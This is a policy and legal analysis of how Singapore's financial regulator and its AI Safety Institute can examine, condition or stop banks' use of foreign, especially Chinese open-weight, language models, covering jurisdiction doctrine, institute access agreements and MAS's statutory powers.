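# Authority over foreign AI models in Singapore's financial sector, and the limits of national AI safety institutes

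## What is a foreign AI model, and what does it mean to have jurisdiction over one?

A foreign AI model is one whose original developer is based outside the country where the model is used. Banks and insurers in Singapore can use such models from China, the United States and elsewhere. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, supervises these institutions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a publicly backed body, studies and tests advanced AI, and other agencies administer laws on matters such as personal data and cybersecurity. How far any of these bodies can examine a model, attach conditions to its use or stop its use depends on who trained it, who provides it, whose computers run it, and which countries those people and machines are in.

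Suppose that a bank in Singapore drafts its loan documents with Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A loan officer enters the borrower's details and the terms of the loan, then corrects the model's draft and sends it out. Some months later, the bank's auditors notice that the drafts often leave out a clause protecting borrowers who repay early. An official wants to know whether the fault comes from the model's training, a later alteration or the bank's own instructions, and may want the bank to stop using the model in the meantime. Whom the official can question, and whom the official can order to act, depends on how the bank obtained the model.

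The developer is whoever trained the model, here Alibaba. The deployer is whoever uses it in a business process, here the bank. The supplier, if there is one, is whoever provides it as a product or service, which may be Alibaba, a cloud company or a software vendor.

A language model need not have a supplier, because anyone with a copy of its weights and powerful enough computers can run it without the developer's help or knowledge. The weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training until the model's output is useful. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines them as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Otherwise the developer can offer only a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers and which customers reach over a network. Bankers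 and journalists in Singapore usually call open-weight models "open-source", though many people reserve that term for releases that include the training data and code, a degree of openness that Meinhardt and colleagues call uncommon.

### Four routes into a bank

In the simplest arrangement, the bank subscribes to a service abroad. The loan officer's text goes to the supplier's computers, perhaps in Hangzhou or Virginia, and the draft comes back. The borrower's details have then left Singapore, and what happens to them depends on the supplier's terms and the law where the servers are. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, was an early example of this worry. *Firms in Singapore eye DeepSeek benefits, but cautious about data security risks* (Chia and Chiang, 2025) reported that the app version retained prompts and results for training, and that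 experts were unsure how much data the company kept or scrutinised.

A subscriber has a supplier to contract with, and the contract can provide valuable legal protection. Chia and Chiang noted that enterprise agreements come with indemnity clauses, under which the vendor takes on certain legal risks such as copyright claims, and that Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, Google and OpenAI all offered them. Rajesh Sreenivasan, a technology lawyer at the Singapore firm Rajah and Tann, pointed out to them that DeepSeek had no enterprise product at the time.

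Singapore can give orders to the subscribing bank. It can give orders to the supplier only to the extent that the supplier has something in Singapore, such as an office, staff, money or a subsidiary. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have Singapore units. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying advanced AI to these units. But a subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent. The Singapore unit may hold no training records and have no role in running the model, so a valid order to it can still produce very little.

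The same Qwen model can also run in a Singapore data centre, on machines owned by a cloud company that may not be Chinese. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow broad use, modification and redistribution, as Meinhardt and colleagues explain, so an American cloud company may offer either model without a special agreement. The bank then contracts with the cloud company. Borrowers' details can stay in Singapore if the contract fixes the location, although backups and support staff abroad can still result in data leaving the country. The cloud company's home government may also have legal claims on data the company controls.

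Singapore has much more reach here because the machines and at least some of the supplier's staff are on its territory. An official could find out from the cloud company which version of the model ran on a given day, what it logged and who had access. But an American cloud company could not tell the official why Qwen drops a clause, because it has the finished weights, which anyone can get, and no special knowledge of how Alibaba made them. If the bank had bought the service from Alibaba's own cloud business, the supplier and the developer would belong to the same group, and a question put to the local unit might reach the engineers.

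A bank with its own hardware can download a model's weights and run the model on its own servers, without a supplier. Nothing the loan officer types needs to leave the building, and the developer cannot switch off or alter the model overnight, as a host can. Singapore has jurisdiction over the whole operation, including the copy of the model, which it could order the bank to preserve, hand over for examination or delete.

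The bank has no counterparty, so nobody owes it an explanation of the training data, notice of a discovered flaw or compensation for a bad draft. A public licence permits use of the model but gives the bank almost no assurances, and both Apache 2.0 and MIT provide the work "as is", without warranty. Running the model in-house keeps the borrower's data inside the bank, but it does not change what training has already put into the weights.

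Finally, a foreign model can reach the bank inside another product. For example, the bank may buy contract-drafting software that a local vendor built on Qwen, or on a derivative that someone made by training Qwen further. NCS, a technology services company owned by the Singapore telecoms group Singtel, has put Qwen into its own products, including an assistant called NCS GPT, according to Computer Weekly's *NCS* (2026). NCS has disclosed this, but a bank whose vendor kept quiet could use a Chinese model for years without knowing it. The licences are little help, because they require notices to accompany copies of the model, and a vendor that runs the model on its own servers gives the bank no copy. Derivatives make a model's origins even harder to trace, and there are many of them. Meinhardt and colleagues report that models derived from Chinese ones made up 63% of all new derivatives on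 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2025.

The bank has a contract for a product of this kind, but the contract may not mention the model. The data goes wherever the vendor, or the vendor's own supplier, runs its software. Singapore has authority over the bank, and over the vendor if it is local, but someone must discover that the product uses a foreign model before Singapore can ask about it.

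How hard banks should have to look is disputed. When MAS consulted on its AI risk guidelines, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, or ASIFMA (2026), asked it to concentrate on AI that an institution buys directly from a supplier. The association argued that extending the same expectations to AI that a third party uses while providing some other service would take in "a very broad range of third-party relationships". The concern about workload is fair, since a bank's law firms, translators and call centres may all use AI, but this breadth is also why a model can go unnoticed there. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*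 (2026) reported that they make institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even where third parties develop, operate or provide it.

### Which foreign models Singapore's banks use

The public record on this is short, and most of it concerns one bank, the Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation (OCBC).

In February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Chia and Chiang found that major companies in Singapore, including banks, had rules that essentially barred employees from using such generative AI tools for work because the tools needed due diligence first. They understood that OCBC's staff laptops blocked external chatbots that failed the bank's security requirements, including DeepSeek's. The government left the decision to firms. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information said that it did not generally comment on commercial products, and it advised companies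 to weigh the merits and risks of each, including compliance with the law.

The same article shows that this caution was about where the data went. OCBC and UOB, another of the three large local banks, already ran customised chatbots on internal servers. Donald MacDonald, the head of OCBC's group data office, said the bank built its generative AI on open-source models on its own premises to limit leaks, and evaluated every new model before deciding whether to deploy it. In *OpenAI has arrived in Singapore*, an undated article from after R1's release, Lim described a "sandbox" where the bank's data scientists tried out new open models each week as they appeared. The article names Llama 3.2, from the American company Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. OCBC said only one of its generative AI applications, a writing and research assistant for staff, relied on an external model.

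MacDonald gave Lim three reasons for preferring open models. They caught up with closed ones quickly enough, much of the bank's work involved information that could not leave its firewall, and they were cheap to run on processors the bank already owned. In August 2025 he told CFOtech Asia that a single contact-centre application would have cost $3 million in usage fees in the public cloud, and that the bank had 30 such applications. These reasons apply to good open-weight models from any country, and by the second half of 2025 a large share of the good ones were Chinese.

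In August 2025 OCBC had about 30 internal tools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Silicon Valley on Edge*. The bank used Google's open model Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to write computer code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. It was therefore using DeepSeek's model in an internal tool within six months of keeping DeepSeek's chatbot off staff laptops. The two decisions are consistent if the chatbot, a hosted service, is treated separately from the model's weights.

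That article is the best public evidence that a named Singapore bank uses Chinese models, but it is a third-hand account. The Korean newspaper took the story from the Yonhap news agency, which took it from the Wall Street Journal, though the article does quote an OCBC representative. The representative said that the bank wanted to avoid depending on any one model and switched when it found a better one, so a list from August 2025 is poor evidence of what the bank runs in December 2026. According to the article, the bank used Google's model for document work, and nothing in it suggests that Qwen or DeepSeek handled loan agreements. More recently, in *AI here to stay despite tech bifurcation* (Goh, 2026), OCBC's chief executive, Tan Teck Long, supported combining open and closed models to balance cost and security. He observed that many Chinese models are open, so users can bring them in-house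 and adapt them, while closed models, which are more common among American ones, are quick to set up but a black box to the user. His remarks concern strategy and don't establish which models OCBC runs.

Less information is available about other institutions. Nimish Panchmatia of DBS, the third of the large local banks, told The Edge Singapore that DBS could deploy the most suitable language model from any provider and change models quickly, which describes what its systems permit rather than which models it uses. The insurer Prudential, which opened an AI laboratory in Singapore in November 2024, told Lim that it used selected open and proprietary models. One project there used Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for medical questions, to help process claims. American models like this one are also foreign and raise the same questions of jurisdiction. Fakti.bg's *Large Western companies have begun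 to implement Chinese artificial intelligence*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that HSBC and Standard Chartered, British banks with large operations in Singapore, have begun to use AI from Chinese developers. The claim concerns the two groups as a whole rather than their Singapore operations specifically.

The strongest statement about the wider market comes from NCS, which has its own products to sell. At a media briefing ahead of its annual forum in July 2026, its chief AI officer, Edward Chen, said that the best open-weight models came from China, "with very good adoption among our clients", and that even government customers were open to them. At the forum, NCS announced a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business and launched a set of platforms that let regulated customers, including financial firms, choose the model themselves and keep the whole system in-house. Chen's account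 is believable, since NCS sees many clients' systems from the inside and also works with American developers. But Computer Weekly's report of it contains no numbers and names no bank.

Global figures are consistent with this, but they don't settle anything about Singapore. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American ones for 15.8%. A bank that runs a model on its own servers would not appear in OpenRouter's count and might appear in Hugging Face's only once, as an anonymous download. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source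 of data captures all use, because people can run open models on any adequate hardware. In its report on AI in financial services, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF, 2026) similarly wrote that the sector lacked "a consistent, global evidence base".

Several financial institutions in Singapore probably run Chinese models, and there is fair evidence that OCBC has done so. Nobody outside the institutions and their supervisor can say how many do, for which tasks, or with what customer data.

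### A Singapore model with a Chinese base

Even a complete inventory would not settle which models count as foreign. SEA-LION is a family of language models for Southeast Asia from AI Singapore, a national programme launched by the government's National Research Foundation. Singapore put S$70 million into a national model programme in December 2023. TechNode reported that AI Singapore switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's for Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which is built on Qwen3-32B.

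Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that Alibaba provided the base model and technical support for the later stages of training, while AI Singapore curated the regional data, optimised the model and evaluated it on Southeast Asian language tasks. The base model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The additional training used a little over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian material, about 0.3% of the original quantity. This proportion understates AI Singapore's contribution, because late training can change a model's behaviour far more than its volume suggests, but it shows how much of the model was built before AI Singapore began work on it.

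Suppose the bank drops Qwen and drafts its loan documents with Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. The model is still foreign by the origin of its weights, and a ban on Chinese models that classified them by their original developer would stop a bank in Singapore from using a product of Singapore's own national programme. If the ban classified models by who last trained them, the bank could use this model, but it could also use any Chinese model that a local firm had trained for a few extra days. The earlier versions, built on Meta's models, raised the same problem with an American base.

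The difficulty arises because "foreign" covers several separate worries. One is that borrowers' data may go abroad, which does not happen with a downloaded model. Another is that nobody within the regulator's reach is accountable for the model. Here AI Singapore can answer for its own data and tests, but it can say little about the 36 trillion tokens used in the original training. A third is that the original training may have left errors, biases or hidden behaviour in the weights. For this worry, the base model matters more than the name on the download page. A rule would be easier to apply if it specified which worry it addressed instead of naming a country.

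### Authority to make rules and authority to enforce them

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for given persons or conduct, and it can extend well beyond the state's borders. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance, for example by searching, seizing, arresting, inspecting or collecting a fine, and it is normally limited to the state's own territory.

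States usually make rules under the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what people do on its territory. This principle fully covers the loan bank, because its officers work in Singapore and its borrowers sign there. Singapore may therefore regulate how the bank prepares contracts, even if the software it uses is foreign. If the bank is a Singapore company, the nationality principle also lets Singapore make rules for the bank's branches abroad.

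Alibaba's engineers, who trained the model in China, are a harder case. To make rules for them, a state has to rely on the effects principle, which lets it regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. American courts did much to establish this principle. In the 1945 Alcoa case, a federal appeals court held that American competition law could apply to agreements made abroad among aluminium producers if the parties intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Other governments long resented the doctrine, and some still accept only a narrow form of it, but many now have similar competition laws.

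Intention matters a good deal in applying this to AI. If Alibaba sells the bank a subscription, it has a paying customer in Singapore and can foresee that a bad draft will hurt somebody there. If the bank downloads Qwen without contacting Alibaba, the link is weak, because Alibaba offered the weights to the whole world without targeting anyone in particular. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 is closer to the subscription case. Alibaba helped train the model for the region, and Hon Keat Choong, who runs Alibaba's cloud business in Singapore, said the company looked forward to enabling more enterprises and public bodies to build applications. Singapore would have a respectable argument for regulating that collaboration, which it would lack for an anonymous download.

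The classic authority on both kinds of jurisdiction is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1927. In August 1926 a French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that only the state whose flag the ship flew could try him for something he did on board.

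The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. On prescriptive jurisdiction, the court held that international law leaves states wide discretion to apply their laws to persons and acts outside their territory unless a specific rule forbids it. Turkey could therefore treat the offence as having taken place on the Turkish ship, where its effects were felt. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now reject the broad presumption in favour of the state and look for a genuine connection between the state and the conduct. The court was stricter on enforcement, holding that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, and this part of the ruling has lasted.

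Turkey could hold Demons because he had come ashore in Constantinople. If the *Lotus* had turned back to Marseille, Turkey's law would have been the same, but Turkey could not have held him. Singapore is in a similar position with the developer of the bank's model. It can pass a law requiring every developer whose model drafts loan agreements in Singapore to disclose how it tested the model, and the effects principle may justify that law. But Singapore has no right to send inspectors to Hangzhou or San Francisco to check. If the developer has a subsidiary or bank account in Singapore, Singapore can act against those, as Turkey could against Demons. Otherwise it can ask the Chinese or American authorities for help, which they may refuse. Remote inspection is legally uncertain, because states disagree about whether officials break the rule in *Lotus* when they log in to a server abroad from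 their own country.

MAS can instead act indirectly, by putting the condition on the bank. It does not need power over Alibaba to tell a bank that it should not rely on a hosted model unless the supplier discloses certain test results. The supplier must then disclose them or lose the customer. How well this works depends on how much the supplier wants Singapore's banks as customers, and a very large company may not want them much. If the bank has downloaded the model's weights for free, the developer has no sale to lose, so Singapore's full legal power over the bank gives it no leverage over the developer.

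## What may Singapore's AI Safety Institute do?

The Singapore AI Safety Institute may test any AI model it can obtain, publish what it finds and advise the government. It does not appear to have legal power to make a bank hand over a model or a developer explain one, and neither banks nor developers have to act on its findings. An official who wanted to know why Qwen drops a clause from loan agreements could ask the institute to investigate, but the institute would need the bank's consent to see how the bank had set up the model.

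### Origin, funding and direction

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The government launched the centre in June 2022 to work on what the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls trust technologies in *About Trust Technologies*, such as ways to share data without exposing personal details and tools for evaluating AI systems. IMDA, which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, designated the centre as the AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

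IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre with a S$50 million grant that began on 1 October 2022. The grant predates the centre's designation as the institute by almost 20 months and also pays for research on data sharing and the training of 100 specialists, so it should not be treated as the institute's budget. The National Research Foundation also launched AI Singapore, so if the institute had to assess Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, it would be judging another of its funder's projects.

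Professor Lam Kwok Yan is the centre's executive director. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes IMDA as its "overall government agency". IMDA develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes, and it carries out the technical work with the centre. The institute's name therefore covers both a regulator and a group of university researchers, which have very different legal positions.

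In 2024 the institute had four areas of research. Testing and evaluation studies how to find out what a model does. Safe model design, development and deployment covers the whole life of a system. Content assurance deals with the risks of AI-generated material, for example by marking it so people can trace its source. Governance and policy research informs the government's AI frameworks. The Digital Trust Centre lists projects at NTU, the National University of Singapore and the state research agency A*STAR. One of them uses language models to attack other language models and expose their weaknesses.

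The institute now concentrates on testing models in several languages and cultures, testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and studying social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Multilingual testing is useful to a bank whose customers write in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. But none of its listed subjects is specific to lending or insurance, and general tests can miss mistakes that matter there. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* gives the example of a model that read "collateral ligament" in a medical report and interpreted "collateral" as security for a loan, which ruined the rest of its analysis. The article lists finance among the industries that need their own tests.

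### Legal powers

A public body in Singapore needs legal authority to compel a private company to do something. No Singapore statute appears to authorise the institute to demand information, obtain a model, enter premises, order a change or impose a penalty. Such powers are unlikely because IMDA created the institute by designation, an administrative decision, and an agency cannot give itself or another body a power to search or fine that Parliament has not granted. NTU is a company limited by guarantee. Although the state funds much of its work, its researchers have no more authority over a bank than researchers at any other university.

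IMDA does have statutory powers. The Telecommunications Act lets it license operators, give them directions and fine them for breaches. The Broadcasting Act lets it act against certain harmful online content, including by having internet providers block it. IMDA also serves as the Personal Data Protection Commission, whose powers over personal data do extend to banks.

The institute cannot simply use these powers, because Parliament gave them to its partner, IMDA, for particular purposes. A court can quash an order that an agency makes for a different purpose. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers is not providing a telecommunications or broadcasting service, so IMDA could not properly use the Acts governing those services to obtain the bank's model for the institute to study. If a case did fall under one of IMDA's laws, IMDA could use the institute's tests as evidence, but IMDA would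 have to make the order itself.

Suppose the institute published a report showing that Qwen often leaves out the early-repayment clause when a loan officer writes in Malay. The report would not oblige the bank to stop using Qwen, or even to reply. Alibaba would have no duty to correct the model, and the cloud company hosting it could keep offering it. But MAS could ask the bank what it had done about the problem, and a borrower who sued could cite the report to argue that the bank had been warned. In both cases the bank's obligations would come from financial regulation or the general law, and the report would serve as evidence.

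The institute also has influence through guidance. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents that draws partly on the institute's work (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The kit advises companies to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. It also recommends checking what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. On the same day the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, announced the first five private firms it had accredited to test AI applications. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing. A bank could follow the kit and hire one of these firms, but the scheme does not require it to.

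In February 2026, Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) how it intended to audit AI models accessible in Singapore against the country's voluntary governance framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it had sought to offer practical support, such as guidelines. In answer to another question about high-risk uses of AI, MDDI said that sector guidelines might not require compliance at first but gave agencies useful feedback for future policy. It cited MAS's AI risk guidelines, which were then under consultation, as an example.

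### How the institute gets access to models

The lack of legal power matters least for open-weight models, because the institute can download Qwen just as a bank can and repeat a test thousands of times on the same version.

This would partly help the institute investigate the loan documents. The institute could give the original Qwen a set of invented loans and check whether it omits the clause. If it does, the original training is a likely cause, but the institute could not tell which training material was responsible, because Alibaba has not published all of it. If it doesn't, the institute would need the bank's instructions and any altered version of the model, which only the bank or its vendor could provide.

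The institute can subscribe to a hosted model like any other customer and see roughly what a bank would see, which is useful for checking a product that banks already use. But the supplier may update the model between tests, and the terms of service may forbid some of the hostile testing that safety researchers do. A subscription also gives no access to unreleased models.

This last limitation became more pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to selected firms. The model could endanger banks everywhere, but an institute without an arrangement with Anthropic could not examine it.

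Two months later, on 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. TechNode Global reported that it covers joint research, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The research includes agents and ways of testing models in different languages. IMDA, the institute and Microsoft will write a white paper for the framework on what governments and infrastructure operators need from access and what model providers must consider before granting it. As reported, the memorandum is an agreement to work out how access should operate, but it does not entitle the institute to test any particular model.

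Microsoft was a slightly odd choice, since it is not a leading developer of frontier models. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported IMDA's explanation that Microsoft has its own language model and also offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on its cloud platform. That makes Microsoft well placed to explain how a large supplier controls access. Its contract with another company would determine whether it could let a foreign government test that company's unreleased model.

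In October 2026, Singapore's MDDI signed a memorandum with Anthropic, a frontier developer. The plans include technical exchanges with Singapore's safety and assurance institutions on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The institute may therefore learn a good deal about how Anthropic tests a model without being able to test it before release.

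Both memoranda are with American companies. The institute would need Alibaba's cooperation to ask Qwen's engineers about their training data.

Singapore can also get help from other institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members can compare methods and run tests together, but the network cannot give orders to them or to companies. China was not a founding member, so the network offered no official way to reach Chinese developers.

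Singapore's institute has contributed its knowledge of languages to joint work with other institutes. It worked with the Japanese institute to translate local safety tests, and with the Canadian institute to study whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. It also worked with the Korean institute to test whether agents leak data while doing routine tasks. Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation with Britain in November 2024. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* lists safety testing frameworks and the exchange of knowledge between the two institutes among the memorandum's aims. These institutes can share methods and findings, but an institute that has tested an unreleased model under a confidential agreement may not be free to share what it learned.

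### Institutes in other countries

The UK AI Security Institute has much better access than Singapore's institute but no more legal power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the government said the institute was not a regulator. In October 2025 a member of parliament asked the government to assess the effects of mandatory testing before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the institute evaluated models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested over 30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

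The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI also obtains models by agreement. Anthropic has formal agreements with it, and in November 2024 CAISI's predecessor and the British institute did their first joint evaluation of an Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Microsoft had signed agreements with both CAISI and the British institute by June 2026.

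CAISI has an advantage that Singapore cannot copy. The developers it works with are mostly American and depend on the American government for permits, contracts and export rules, so they have reasons to cooperate beyond CAISI's own powers. Britain is a better comparison because it, like Singapore, mostly tests other countries' models. It started early and has tested more than 30 models, which gives developers some reason to expect useful results. Singapore may be able to earn similar access in time, particularly for tests in Southeast Asian languages, which developers in San Francisco are less able to run themselves.

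Japan's institute opened in February 2024 and operates within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It writes guidance, studies evaluation methods and coordinates work among ministries. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation from businesses and contains no penalties for refusing it. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the institute to collaborate on evaluation methods and monitor trends in the field.

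South Korea has gone furthest in writing its institute into law. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research organisation, and the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for such a body. But the Act gives the science minister the main powers to investigate companies and order corrections. The Korean institute therefore has a firmer legal basis than Singapore's, but it is not a regulator. Anthropic's AI safety agreement in Seoul is with the science ministry and includes evaluating models in Korean and sharing information on cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*.

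### Why the institutes lack regulatory powers

Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest studied the British, American and Japanese institutes in 2024 and found that all three lacked regulatory powers, were technical in character and focused on the safety of advanced AI.

One reason for this design is that tests are not yet reliable enough to support orders and fines. A regulator that bans a model for failing a test has to show that the test measures something real and that another laboratory would get a similar result. Lam observes that early testing is often exploratory, and that researchers still need to classify the risks of AI and develop rigorous tests for each type. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said when he signed the Singapore memorandum that "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are" when the company trains a new model.

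Technical bodies also had the advantage of speed. A government can set up a research team or rename an existing centre in months, while a new regulator usually needs legislation and agreement on what companies must do. Officials may also hope that developers will speak more frankly to an institute that cannot punish them. This is plausible, but a company has less reason to be frank if it expects the institute to pass its findings to a regulator.

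Singapore's government does not seem to regard the present arrangement as permanent. In September 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, but the institute has no equivalent power over a model.

The main objection to voluntary access is that it depends on the goodwill of the companies being evaluated. They can choose which evaluators to admit, how long to give them and what to show them. They may also try to influence what the evaluators publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent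 reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Those negotiations concerned evaluators working inside the companies, where trade secrets are a legitimate worry. Still, if prominent evaluators have to negotiate over what they may publish, a small country's institute is unlikely to get better terms. IMDA has acknowledged a version of this problem. After the head of a Singapore AI company observed that most providers launch their products without structured testing, IMDA's article on multicultural AI concluded that safety "cannot rely on individual providers doing the right thing voluntarily". It proposed building up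 testing tools and services.

Singapore also has commercial ties to one of the companies, Anthropic. Koh reported that GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and that more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use the company's coding tool. DBS is also a customer. These ties may make Anthropic more willing to listen to Singapore, but they could also make the government reluctant to publicise a bad result. There is no public evidence that they have affected the institute's work.

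The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because Alibaba cannot take back a copy of Qwen or bargain over what the institute publishes about it. For unreleased models, access is a serious problem that legal powers may only partly solve. The European Union's AI Office can legally demand documents and request access to frontier models, yet Constantin reported that the office had struggled to get access, including to Anthropic's Mythos.

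## What may the Monetary Authority of Singapore require of a bank that uses a foreign model?

MAS can require a bank to explain how it uses a model, open its records to inspectors, and change or stop that use. These powers come from the laws under which MAS licenses the bank, so they apply in the same way wherever the model comes from. But the bank can give MAS only the information it has or can find out. If Alibaba has told nobody why Qwen drops the early-repayment clause, MAS cannot learn the reason by ordering the bank to explain it.

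MAS has dealt with AI itself mostly through Guidelines, which are not law. The type of instrument determines whether a bank must follow a provision about its model or would merely be unwise to ignore it.

### Acts, Notices and Guidelines

The Banking Act 1970 governs banks, the Insurance Act 1966 governs insurers, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 gives MAS certain powers over all kinds of financial institutions. Parliament passed these Acts, which also authorise MAS to write more detailed rules.

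MAS publishes many of these rules as Notices. A Notice binds every institution in a class, such as all banks, and breaking one is generally an offence that carries a fine. MAS can also give a binding direction to a single institution.

Guidelines describe what MAS regards as good practice. A bank commits no offence by departing from them, but MAS considers how well the bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. A bank that MAS judges to be risky can expect closer supervision and may have to hold more capital.

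Suppose the loan bank never tested Qwen in Malay. If a Notice required the test, the bank would already have broken the law. If only Guidelines recommended it, an MAS inspector would record a weakness and ask the bank to correct it by some date. If the bank refused, MAS could issue a direction, and ignoring the direction would be an offence. MAS can therefore make a recommendation in the Guidelines compulsory for one bank while it remains legally optional for the others.

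MAS can also turn Guidelines into law for everyone. In 2019 it moved some basic security measures, such as installing security patches and protecting administrators' accounts, from its guidelines on technology risk into a binding Notice on cyber hygiene. It later did much the same for banks' outsourcing.

The financial industry prefers Guidelines for AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that, according to MAS, respondents to its consultation expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. Firms have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but there is also a good technical reason for them, because a Notice that prescribed a particular test for language models in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. The drawback is that a bank and its inspector can disagree in good faith about whether the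 bank has done enough, and the bank can keep using the model while they argue.

### What MAS can inspect and what it can order

The Banking Act allows MAS to inspect a bank's books under conditions of secrecy, including those of a Singapore bank's branches abroad, and to require the bank to send it information. At the loan bank, inspectors could ask which version of Qwen ran on a given day, read the bank's standing instructions to the model, and compare a sample of drafts with the agreements that borrowers signed. They could also ask why nobody noticed the missing clause for months. MAS has similar powers over insurers under the Insurance Act.

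The AI Safety Institute would need the bank's consent to see any of this. MAS would not, but secrecy rules cover what it collects, so it could not simply pass the bank's files to the institute's researchers at NTU. Secrecy is also one reason the public knows little about which models banks use.

Inspection is harder when a foreign bank's head office runs the model. If the Singapore business of a British bank uses a drafting tool that runs on servers in London, MAS can question that business and demand its records, but it can't send inspectors into the London data centre on its own authority. It would have to rely on the bank's cooperation or ask British regulators for help. They are more likely to help than a government with no stake would be, because they have their own interest in how the group manages technology.

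Under the Banking Act, MAS can give banks binding directions about how they operate when the public interest calls for it. Since 2024, it has also been able to set requirements under the Financial Services and Markets Act for how any financial institution manages technology risk and uses technology safely and soundly to deliver financial services. The maximum fine for breaking a technology-risk requirement under that Act is S$1 million. This is small for a large bank, but MAS can also restrict the bank's business or, in an extreme case, revoke its licence.

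A language model that drafts loan agreements is technology that a bank uses to deliver a financial service, so MAS can order the bank to stop using it, even though Parliament did not write these powers with language models in mind. MAS could direct a single bank to stop using Qwen for a single task, or issue a Notice that restricts a type of model at every bank. There is no public record of MAS doing either.

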